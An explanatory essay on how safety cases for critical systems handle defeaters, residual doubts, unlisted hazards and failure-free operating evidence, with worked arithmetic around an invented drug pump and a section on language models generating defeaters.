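
In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein turned this into a method for safety cases called eliminative argumentation. The team starts from the claim that the pump is unsafe, divides it into the ways the pump might be unsafe, called defeaters, and tries to refute each one. It accepts that the pump is safe only when it has eliminated every defeater.

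The conclusion depends on the list of ways being complete. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an argument over a list of hazards shows only that we know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, which is weaker than showing that it is safe in all circumstances. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* likewise concedes that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will identify every relevant defeater.

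Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein measure confidence with a Baconian score, the number of defeaters resolved out of the number identified. A team that has identified ten defeaters and resolved nine has a score of 9|10.

As percentages, 9|10 and 90|100 are both 90%, but the first case has one unresolved defeater and the second has ten. The second team has also examined ten times as many defeaters. Neither score shows how many defeaters the team missed. If the first case had 12 real defeaters and the second had 500, the first team missed 2 and the second missed 400. With the same scores, the first team would have missed 490 and the second only 2 if the first case had 500 real defeaters and the second had 102.

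The score can also reward the wrong behaviour. A team at 9|10 that discovers a serious new defeater drops to 9|11, or 82%, although it now understands its pump better. If it lists 90 trivial defeaters and dismisses them all, it rises to 99|100. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers and found that teams mostly handle defeaters ad hoc. It warns that poor records of how a team found and resolved its defeaters make it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. The score is useful for tracking how much of a known list remains, as long as the reader sees both numbers and the open defeaters.

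### Should resolving a defeater raise confidence?

Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, describes confidence as increasing when engineers mitigate defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby instead assess a claim with a refuted defeater as if nobody had ever raised that defeater, so refutation only restores the confidence that the challenge removed.

Which is right depends on whether the assessor's earlier figure allowed for this doubt. Suppose an assessor was 90% confident in the overdose claim, and 3 points of the remaining 10% came from the possibility that the testers had used the wrong software and missed a fatal fault. When the fingerprints match, that possibility disappears, and confidence rises to 0.90 / 0.97, or about 93%. If the assessor had never considered the version, they reached 90% by taking the right version for granted. Raising the defeater should then have lowered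 the figure, and refuting it brings the figure back to 90%.

A search can also raise confidence by finding nothing. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the pump has a serious flaw, and a reviewer would find such a flaw 60% of the time. The reviewer looks and finds none. The chance of a flaw is now

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 0.043

so confidence rises from 90% to almost 96%. With a reviewer who would find the flaw only 5% of the time, it rises to 90.5%. The number of false alarms the reviewer raised and withdrew along the way doesn't enter the calculation. What counts is how often this kind of search finds a flaw that is really there.

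Confirming a defeater can increase safety but reduce confidence. The pump is safer once the engineers have removed the surge. But the assessor has learned that the team's hazard list was incomplete, and might reasonably trust the rest of it less.

### When may the search stop?

Rushby takes his stopping rule from the theory of knowledge. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Rushby says that if this were a safety case, Alice would be at fault for failing to consider that the clock might be broken and to look for evidence either way.

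His standard is indefeasibility. A belief is indefeasibly justified if the believer has considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change the belief. In a safety case, this means that no credible new information would change the decision to put the system into service. Known doubts may remain if the team has examined each one and made a conscious decision about it.

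The obvious objection is that nobody can check this using only the case itself. Before the nurse's question, the pump's case looked complete to everyone who had worked on it, and it would have looked the same if there had been no surge to find. Rushby concedes that "we lack omniscience" and that the best anyone can achieve is adequately justified belief. His more realistic version of the standard is that we cannot imagine any new evidence that would change our minds. But a less imaginative team will meet that standard sooner.

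Rushby replies that the standard requires developers and reviewers to search actively for defeaters, document them, including those they refuted, and close any gap they can see in the reasoning. Suppose a team says that its subclaims *suggest* the parent claim without quite implying it. Some missing condition, *a*, would make the step sound. Leaving *a* out would be irresponsible if the team knows anything about it, and if the team knows nothing about it, they can't say how much doubt the gap represents. The team should therefore state the condition explicitly, as with the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete, so that reviewers can question the evidence for it.

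This is a good reason to aim for indefeasibility, but indefeasibility is less useful for deciding when to stop looking for doubts. Rushby does not see how to measure the rigour of the search, and recommends only that the team justify each step "as rigorously as feasible". An assessor who is told that a case is indefeasible learns that its writers have run out of objections, and has to ask who looked for objections and how.

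### Confirmation bias and outside reviewers

Rushby says the main objection to safety cases is that they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have spent two years on the pump will probably be pleased by 10,000 clean runs and not ask whether the oracle could have detected an overdose that doesn't show up in an hourly total. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) accept this as a valid concern about any case that relies on human judgment.

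Developers can counter the bias themselves by deliberately raising doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building a case for the opposite claim, particularly when a team is struggling to support the original or doubts someone else's argument. An engineer asked to show that the pump does overdose patients has a reason to look for situations the tests left out.

Rushby thinks the most effective remedy is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. The aircraft software standard DO-178C requires some of this. For the most critical software, it sets 71 objectives, and people independent of the developers must do the assurance work for 33 of them. For the least critical of the four levels Rushby lists, it sets 26 objectives and requires independence for 5. Rushby reports that, as of 2017, investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw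 in software development, although flawed specifications had contributed to some. He adds that nobody understands well why the guidelines work, so the safety record cannot show how much independence contributed.

Outside review also fails if the reviewers are not independent. Design faults in the MCAS flight-control system caused the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Boeing was not following established safety requirements, and that the US aviation regulator's oversight was weak and may have served Boeing's interests.

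### Structured ways of looking

Some methods try to draw more doubts from the people already on the team. In a premortem, the team imagines that the pump has been in service for a year and has killed a patient, and each person writes down how it happened. People find it easier to explain a death they have been told to assume than to tell colleagues that their design may be dangerous. The result still depends on who takes part, since a team of programmers probably won't describe the surge that a nurse who has straightened hundreds of tubes may think of.

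Hazard analysis methods rely less on inspiration. In one, analysts work forwards from each component, considering how it could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the events that could combine to cause it. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the design flow by flow and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Applying "no" and "more" to the fluid in the tube would bring the team close to identifying the surge. The component method could easily miss it, because no part of the pump breaks when a tube kinks.

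These methods examine the system, whereas a search for defeaters also examines the argument. A hazard and operability study might never reveal that the testers used the wrong software. Conversely, a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, attribute this point to Graydon, who in 2025 also objected that some researchers had redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in the logic.

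Reviewers can check the argument itself using lists of critical questions from philosophy. Douglas Walton described about 30 common patterns of argument, each with questions that test it. An argument from expert opinion has six questions, one of which is how credible the expert is as a source. A reviewer could use these six wherever the pump's safety case relies on an engineer's judgment.

To draw confidence from a search that finds nothing, an assessor needs to know how often that kind of search finds a flaw when there is one. Neither Rushby nor Bloomfield and Rushby give this figure for any of these searches. The organisation in the last section found about 25 new problems when it began to question its own arguments, which shows that a search can be productive but not how many problems were left.

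### A taxonomy of past defeaters

Reviewers can also start from what has gone wrong in other cases. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that included defeaters. Many papers contained part of a safety case but never mentioned a defeater. After adding arguments that they had written themselves for small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them independently labelled each defeater, then revised the labels until they agreed on seven categories:

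| Category | What is wrong | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning is faulty | The battery has never had a fault, so it must be healthy |
| Contextual | An assumption fails in the place of use | The pilot misjudges how long the mission will take |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is unreliable or incomplete | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent | The interference detector cannot pick up new kinds of wireless signal |
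| Structural | The design has a built-in weakness | The transmitter has no backup |
| Adversarial | Someone interferes on purpose | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is incomplete, or the world is random | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

The fallacies come from an earlier classification by Greenwell and colleagues, which covers irrelevant reasons, unacceptable premises and insufficient evidence. The uncertainty category includes "ontological" defeaters, which Gohar and colleagues equate with unknown unknowns. Their example is an unforeseen phenomenon that makes the drone misidentify an obstacle. A reviewer can do little with such an example. Viger gives a similar example of a useless defeater, that some unconsidered factor might undermine one of the case's claims. This is true of every safety case and gives the team nothing to investigate.

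The other categories are more helpful because they direct attention to particular places. If someone asked the pump's team what on a hospital ward could break each of its assumptions, they might well think of a kinked tube. But six arguments are a small sample, and they contain only defeaters that somebody had already thought of. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and that relying on them may limit creativity, especially with new kinds of defeater. They applied the taxonomy to a flight-authorisation case of their own but left user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether it helps reviewers find more flaws.

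### Language models as challengers

A language model can produce a long list of possible defeaters in minutes, and it has no stake in the design. Viger and colleagues used one to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, covering a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Reviewers checked whether each defeater gave concrete information about what was wrong, where in the argument, and why. About 52% met all three criteria, and about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

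Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing safety cases and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. About 23% of the defeaters identified in the study came only from people, and about 30% only from the model. These figures measure what practitioners thought worth recording, but they do not show how many of the defeaters were real flaws or how many real flaws both the people and the model missed.

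Nor do experts agree well on which generated defeaters are good. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed two reviewers' ratings of the 171 defeaters using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same rating to the "why" part of 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each reviewer used each rating, chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest kappa for any part in either case was 0.442. Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training software to do the rating. They trained it on defeaters that the two reviewers had rated alike, so it learned to reproduce human ratings, and nobody checked the ratings against known flaws.

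Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, compared defeaters from two commercial language models, ChatGPT and Gemini, for a case drawn from the report of the HARDENS engineering project. Both models raised similar core risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements. Only Gemini raised configuration management errors, and only ChatGPT raised the lack of version control. The lists held about 40 defeaters, and he speculatively estimated from their overlap that there were about 70 in total. He called the figure "not meaningful", partly because models trained on similar material are not independent. Such models tend to overlook the same things, which makes this kind of estimate too low.

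Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because an invented defeater creates false doubt, which at worst makes engineers too cautious. That is true of a single defeater, but Bloomfield worries that long lists can swamp reviewers and replace their own thinking, and he found the process "somewhat addictive". A team may also feel safer because it used a model to challenge its case, even if the model missed the flaw that matters.

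Bloomfield had such a flaw in mind for the HARDENS case, the defeater he judged most important. Neither model found it, although they did find the general class it belonged to. Newer models may do better than those of 2024 and 2025. To find out, researchers could plant known flaws in real safety cases, count how many a model finds, and run the same test on human reviewers. The test would still only measure how well they find the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to plant.

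## How are the remaining doubts recorded and weighed?

A search for defeaters usually leaves some that the team cannot remove or that would cost too much to remove. Assurance 2.0 lets the team accept such a defeater as a residual doubt if they mark it in the case and justify accepting it. Bloomfield and Rushby give several examples. A system designed to survive one failed sensor may lose two. People make mistakes when they trace requirements by hand. A static analyser may be unable to prove that some code is safe, and the engineer who then has to review it may make a mistake.

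Accepting doubts makes the reasoning slightly circular, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Assessors ignore residual doubts when they judge whether the argument is sound, so they become confident that the system has no dangerous faults by setting aside doubts that might have exposed one. This is legitimate only if the team shows separately that the doubts are too small to matter.

### The record and its four classes

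For each kind of doubt, the team estimates how likely it is to be real, the worst harm that could follow, and how many doubts of that kind the case contains. It also writes down its reasons for those estimates. It then compares the risk with a threshold of concern and puts the doubt in one of four classes:

- Significant: a single doubt exceeds the threshold. The team cannot accept it and must eliminate or mitigate it.
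- Minor: a single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Negligible: even a large number of similar doubts stays below the threshold.

When the assessors make their final decision, the only doubts left should be negligible ones and minor ones that are manageable as a group. Part of the record for the invented drug pump might look like this:

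| Doubt | Likelihood | Worst consequence | Number | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery gauge reads too high with old batteries | Unknown, because the team tested only new ones | The pump stops without warning | 1 | Significant |
| An engineer wrongly dismissed an analyser warning | 0.1% each | Overdose | 100 | Minor, but too many to be manageable |
| Both air sensors fail during one infusion | One in a million infusions | Air enters a vein | 1 | Minor and manageable |
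| A warning about programming style points to a real fault | Almost zero | A later programmer misreads the code | 400 | Negligible |

The team cannot leave the battery gauge as it is. The team could either test old batteries or require hospitals to replace every battery after eighteen months so that the pump never runs on an old one.

The classes depend heavily on judgment. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby gave analyser questions that people settle by hand as a possible example of negligible doubts, but in their later paper they call this kind of doubt minor and give style warnings as the negligible example. Their software scores severity as 4 for significant, 3 for minor, 2 for negligible and 1 for unclassified. If a team sorts its doubts by score, the unclassified ones therefore rank below the negligible ones, even though the team knows least about them.

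### Adding up small doubts

Suppose each analyser warning that the pump's engineers dismissed has a 0.1% chance of hiding a dangerous fault. Adding up the doubts limits the chance that at least one of them does:

10 warnings: at most 10 × 0.001 = 1%

100 warnings: at most 100 × 0.001 = 10%

With a 2% threshold for this group, the team can accept ten warnings but not a hundred, even though the hundredth is no more worrying than the first. Bloomfield and Rushby say of such reviews that "10 might be OK, but not 100."

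The sum is an upper limit because the mistakes may be related. If they are independent, the chance of at least one fault across a hundred warnings is 9.5%. If one misunderstanding would have made all hundred dismissals wrong, and otherwise all were right, that chance is only 0.1%, but the pump would have a hundred faults if the misunderstanding occurred. The expected number of faults is 0.1 in both cases. Correlation affects how the faults cluster, so it doesn't justify less caution.

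Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting statistics on how reliably people do this kind of review. Without them, a team can assume the worst, that every review was wrong and every warning is a real bug. Each bug might cause failures very rarely, but together they could cause them unacceptably often. In that case, the team would need a better automatic prover or a different kind of analysis to check the reviewers' work.

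The team has to consider the consequences of the remaining doubts as well as their number, because many doubts do not always mean a large risk. For example, a self-driving car's vision system may misread scenes quite often because many rare causes add up. But one misread frame may do no harm if the system interprets the frames just before and after it correctly.

### Three sources of doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby also sort residual doubts by where they enter the argument. A doubt about deductiveness is a suspicion that a step has left something out. An evidential doubt concerns whether the evidence supports its claim. An interior doubt concerns the justification for a reasoning step higher up. Together they limit the chance that the top claim is false:

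P(top claim false) ≤ P(something is missing) + P(evidence fails) + P(a justification fails)

The top claim must be true if nothing is missing from the safety case, the evidence supports its claims, and every justification holds. Suppose the chances that these conditions fail for the pump are 2%, 1% and 0.5%, which are invented figures. The chance that its top claim is false is then at most their sum, 3.5%.

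Bloomfield and Rushby see some merit in recording small systematic evidential doubts separately, even though the assessor has already estimated how probable each claim is given its evidence. If an assessor lowers a hundred estimates slightly because reviewers sometimes dismiss real faults, nobody will notice that one weakness affects them all. But an assessor who records the weakness separately must take care not to count it again in the estimates.

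How an interior doubt should be treated depends on its cause. An assessor who believes a step is right but poorly explained can accept this as a residual doubt. If the assessor suspects that the step itself is wrong, the team has to investigate, because correcting it may mean changing the steps around it.

The sum covers everything that might be missing only if the team has identified all of its residual doubts. Before the nurse asked about kinked tubes, the surge was not in the pump's record, so it added nothing to the total. To allow for such hazards, the team needs an entry for those it has not identified.

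### Where an unlisted hazard can enter

The team can add a subclaim labelled "possibly missing" to the step that goes from the listed hazards to the top claim. While the team is still working, this is a reminder to look further. The team deletes it if the worry is unfounded, or replaces it with whatever was missing. If neither happens, Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt to represent "a missing or unknown subcase". The assessor can estimate how likely the doubt is to have no effect and carry that figure up the argument. Viger's objection to such vague defeaters still applies, since they give the team nothing to investigate, and they are useful here only because they keep the allowance for something missing visible.

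A second option is to lower confidence in the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete. In Bloomfield and Rushby's two-hazard example, "everything else" had a weight of 10% and a confidence of 80%. The weighted sum was 90.5%, or 89.6% after allowing for 99% confidence in the sideclaim. Suppose the assessor is less sure that the list is complete:

with 90% confidence in the sideclaim: 0.905 × 0.90 = 0.8145

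Confidence in the parent claim falls by about eight points, to roughly 81%, although the assessor has learned nothing new about either named hazard.

The third option is to change the weight on "everything else". Suppose the assessor raises it from 10% to 30% and keeps the weights of the two named hazards in the same proportion to each other. The weighted sum falls only from 90.5% to 88.2%, because the assessor is still 80% confident that the system can cope with everything else. If that confidence were 20%, the sum at the 30% weight would be 70.2%.

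That 80% therefore needs its own justification. "Everything else" includes the two named hazards occurring together, which the team can study and test. It also includes hazards that nobody has thought of, which only general protections can guard against. A valve at the patient's end of the tube that limits the flow, whatever the cause, would have reduced the surge even though nobody had predicted it. The assessor should weight combinations of known hazards separately from unlisted hazards, because evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

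Lowering the sideclaim to 90% is arithmetically the same as adding another part with a weight of 10% and a confidence of zero, which assumes that the system copes with none of the unlisted hazards. If general protections would deal with half of that part, the result is 0.8145 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 86%.

Assessors should record each doubt in only one of these entries. If "everything else" is taken literally, the three parts cannot leave out a hazard, and the sideclaim needs to cover only other matters, such as whether the parts overlap. An assessor who puts unlisted hazards in the third part and also lowers confidence in the sideclaim because of them counts them twice.

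The weight is usually the better choice. The sideclaim is that the list contains every hazard, and the assessor of a complicated system may be almost certain that it doesn't. Confidence in the top claim would then be close to zero, even if the missing hazards carried only 1% of the risk. With a weight, the assessor can estimate how much the missing hazards matter.

### Looking for a justified allowance

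The main objection is that nobody can find the right weight by studying the case. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that everything else carries 10% of the risk. The pump's team could have chosen the same figure, and would have done so whether or not straightening a kinked tube could kill someone. More evidence about the listed hazards wouldn't help, so the grounds for the weight have to come from outside the case.

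A manufacturer could start with its own history. Suppose it has made 20 earlier pumps and later had to change six because of a hazard missing from the original list. That suggests a 30% chance that the new list is incomplete too, although with only 20 pumps the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The chance could be higher than the count suggests, because the count leaves out hazards that have not yet hurt anyone and those that the manufacturer filed as "unknown" without tracing their cause. It could also be lower, because the team may now search more thoroughly. The figure measures only how often lists are incomplete. To learn how much risk the missing hazards carry, someone has to compare calculated risks with what happened later.

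NASA (2013) proposed adding a "safety performance margin" to calculated risks, based on past differences between calculated and demonstrated safety. Engineers already kept reserves for cost and weight, but safety policies for spacecraft and reactors did not require one for the calculated chance of an accident. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett looked for data they could use to set the size of the margin.

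Their most detailed example is the Space Shuttle. In 1982 a company used engineering judgment to estimate the chance of losing the crew on one flight at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, an analyst who relied more on failure data estimated it at about 1 in 35. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, analysts built a much fuller model and applied it to the Shuttle as it had been on each earlier flight. They estimated the chance for the first flight at about 1 in 12.

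Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk without what engineers had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to see what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. Before the 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger accident, the risk calculated with hindsight was about five times the risk calculated without it, and before the 87th flight it was about three times. Both sets of figures come from a model, not from counts of accidents.

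They made rougher estimates for other systems:

| System | Total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz launchers | 10 |
| Commercial nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | 6 |
| Space Shuttle, before the 25th flight | 5 |
| Space Shuttle, before the 87th flight | 3 |
| Atlas launcher | 3 |
| US Army systems | 3 |
| Delta launcher | about 1 |

A ratio of 5 means that analysts had missed or underestimated the source of 80% of the risk. The evidence for the individual ratios is weak, though. For the launchers, Benjamin and colleagues mostly had no risk analysis from the time, so they inferred the known risk from how the failure rate changed over many launches. Across 15 launch systems, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with a long-term rate of about 7% across all 19 systems they examined. Some of that difference comes from improvements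 in technology, and some early failures had familiar causes. For the hydro-mechanical devices and the Army systems, they assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of two and attributed the rest to unknown and underestimated risks.

The reactor figure depends on three accidents. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide through 2012, or about one every 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study, an early risk analysis of American reactors, had predicted one every 20,000. If that rate had been right worldwide, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The prediction was probably too low, but three accidents are too few to establish by how much. The upper ratio of 10 is even less reliable because it uses only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents.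 Choosing a period because accidents happened in it makes the rate look high.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute both Shuttle accidents to hazards that people had underestimated rather than to hazards nobody had thought of. Engineers already knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, so a longer hazard list would not have prevented either accident. The Shuttle ratios are therefore a poor basis for setting the weight for unlisted hazards, though they are more useful for judging how far a team should distrust its whole calculation.

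The differences between systems may be more useful than any one ratio. The ratio was 10 for Molniya and Soyuz, which Soviet engineers developed under extreme time pressure. It was about 1 for Delta, whose designers started from the older Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues also associate hidden risk with complicated connections between subsystems, designs that go beyond the designers' experience, and poor oversight of suppliers. An assessor can check for all of these in a new pump. A modest revision of a pump that hospitals have used for years deserves a smaller allowance than a new design rushed to market.

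Suppose the pump's case puts the chance of a serious overdose from the listed hazards at 1 in 100,000 infusions. Multiplying that by 3 to 5 gives a range of 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the pump is acceptable only at the original figure, the assessor should want more evidence. But the multiplier comes from spacecraft and may not apply to pumps, so the range is useful mainly for testing whether the decision depends on the list being complete. The assessor also can't convert a ratio of 5 into an 80% weight on "everything else". The ratio compares the risks that remain after the designers have done their work, whereas the weights divide up the possible situations before considering how well the system copes with each.

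Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, turn the same idea into a calculation. They define an analysis completeness factor:

completeness = probability of failure from known causes / total probability of failure

For a new system like the Shuttle, they treat this factor as uncertain, with an average of 0.3. In their example, a risk analysis gives a 10% probability of failure, while experts had expected about 30% before seeing it. Combining the two gives about 32%. The example shows how the calculation works, but it is a weak test because dividing 10% by 0.3 gives 33%, which is already close to what the experts expected.

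If the total is 32% and known causes account for 10%, the probability of failure from unknown causes is (0.32 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 24%. Everett and Dezfuli want analysts to add a branch for unknown causes beneath every event in the model, as well as at the top. In a safety case, this would mean adding an "everything else" part wherever the argument divides a claim by causes or situations. These additions would show which parts of the system are most likely to have hidden weaknesses. But the assessor would have to justify a separate figure for each branch, and the historical data barely support one for the whole system. Everett and Dezfuli add that successful operation can greatly change the estimate for unknown causes while hardly affecting the one for known causes.

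### When a written qualification is better

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a written "sentencing statement" that gives their decision and the reasons for it. In it, the assessors state that they understand the system and its context, explain how they explored doubts, and describe what evidence could disprove their judgment. They can also include conditions on their approval.

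A written condition is better than a number when a doubt can be turned into a limit on use. A hospital can follow the instruction "Replace the battery after eighteen months", whereas a small reduction in confidence for old batteries gives it no instruction and applies equally whether or not it replaces them. Numbers are better for the hundred analyser warnings, because each written caveat can look harmless and nobody can add them up.

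For unlisted hazards, the assessor can give a range and its source if the manufacturer has reliable records of similar pumps. If the pump is the first of its kind, any weight is a guess, and once it enters the calculation it looks just like a measured figure. The assessor should then instead describe how the team searched for hazards, including which methods it used, who took part, and who did not. "No ward nurse reviewed the hazard list" is more useful than a 10% weight, because the manufacturer can ask a nurse to review it.

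Managers can still disregard a written concern when they have a reassuring number. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the Challenger accident, engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. A binding minimum launch temperature would have been more useful than another estimate of the failure rate.

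## What does a long run without failure prove?

While a pump is in use on a hospital ward, any hazard can cause harm, including those missing from its safety case. A year of use without harm is therefore evidence against both listed and unlisted hazards. Few other kinds of evidence cover both. How strong the evidence is depends on the length of the run and on what the assessor had good reason to believe beforehand.

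### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability *p* on every test, and that no test affects another. The probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is very small, *p* is hard to reconcile with a clean record. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

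p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure probability after *n* tests without failure. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6. If a drug pump completes 10,000 runs without failure, the 95% bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer would need 300,000 runs without failure.

It is easy to misread the 95%. In the classical sense, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, it means that a system worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this pump has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. For that, the assessor needs a starting belief. Suppose that nine in ten of a manufacturer's designs fail 3 times in 10,000 and the tenth never fails. After 10,000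 clean runs, the chance that the pump is the good design is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69

The two readings agree if the assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Few engineers believe this, since it implies that a new pump is as likely as not to fail in more than half its runs.

### One failure in a billion hours

If equipment runs continuously for *t* hours without failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*t* per hour. Civil aviation commonly requires a critical system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this with the same confidence would take three billion hours without failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

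*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, at the required failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft carries many critical systems, so a much weaker requirement would be hard to defend.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a shorter test could show. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

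t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A run without failure gives an even chance of another failure-free run of the same length. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving a billion more is about one in a million. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will run that long.

Such a belief could come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined several kinds. One is the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Another comes from having separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one can work when another fails. In experiments this helped, but much less than it would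 if the versions failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. A third is mathematical proof, but it applies to a formal description of the product, which may not match the product or its surroundings. Combining all of these supports stronger claims, but in some real applications the claims would still fall far short of the requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "no solution exists, at present, for the validation of ultra-high dependability" in systems that rely on complex software. They meant that nobody could confirm such reliability before a system enters service. Extremely reliable systems do exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

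In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message of their earlier paper still valid. They explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the testing budget, and they rejected the common reading that nobody can establish one below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then mattered more than the number of tests.

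Designers can sometimes split a requirement into parts small enough to test. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a protection system that failed at most once in ten million demands (occasions when the system has to act). The target probability of failure per demand was 10⁻³ for its software-based primary subsystem and 10⁻⁴ for its hardwired secondary subsystem. By the rule of three, showing that the subsystems meet these targets takes 3,000 and 30,000 demands without a failure, respectively. Multiplying the targets gives 10⁻⁷, but that figure applies to the whole system only if the subsystems fail independently, which testing each one separately cannot show.

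Where no such split is possible, developers usually follow a standard such as DO-178C and assume that the system then meets its target. In *Prediction of Undetected Faults in Safety-Critical Software*, Sundell, Torkar and colleagues call the difference between the failure rate that developers claim and the one they have proved the "prediction gap". Some engineers conclude that probabilities are useless for design faults. Others argue that certification should stay as it is because testing for 10⁻⁹ is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views because the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone quantifies it. They think society can put such a system into service with limited confidence, keep it out of service, or set a looser requirement for its early years and admit that this is a political decision about acceptable risk.

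### Allowing for a mistaken safety argument

A new airliner therefore enters service on the basis of an argument that it is safe, and that argument may be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how such assessments can occasionally be badly wrong. They include the possibility of such an error when they calculate the risk of the next flight.

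Their measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails the next time it has to act. Here each flight counts as one demand. The safety argument claims that the pfd is at most qL, and the assessor believes this with probability pL. If the claim is false, the assessor is still sure that the pfd is no higher than some worse figure, qH. The worst case consistent with these beliefs puts the pfd at exactly qL if the claim is true and exactly qH if it is false, so

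risk on the next demand ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

Suppose the claim is 10⁻⁹, the assessor is 99% sure of it, and the pfd is otherwise at most 10⁻³:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The bound is about 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The arithmetic is the same as for the pump's air sensor earlier, but the claim is far more ambitious. Improving the claim to 10⁻¹² would barely change the bound, while halving the doubt would halve it. A team that has already argued for 10⁻⁹ therefore gains almost nothing on early flights by arguing for a smaller number, and should look for mistakes in its existing argument.

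It can also limit how bad things get if the argument fails. Bishop and colleagues recommend fallback claims, each supported by its own reasons. Suppose that, if the 10⁻⁹ claim is false, the assessor is 90% sure that a separate layer of protection still keeps the pfd below 10⁻⁵:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

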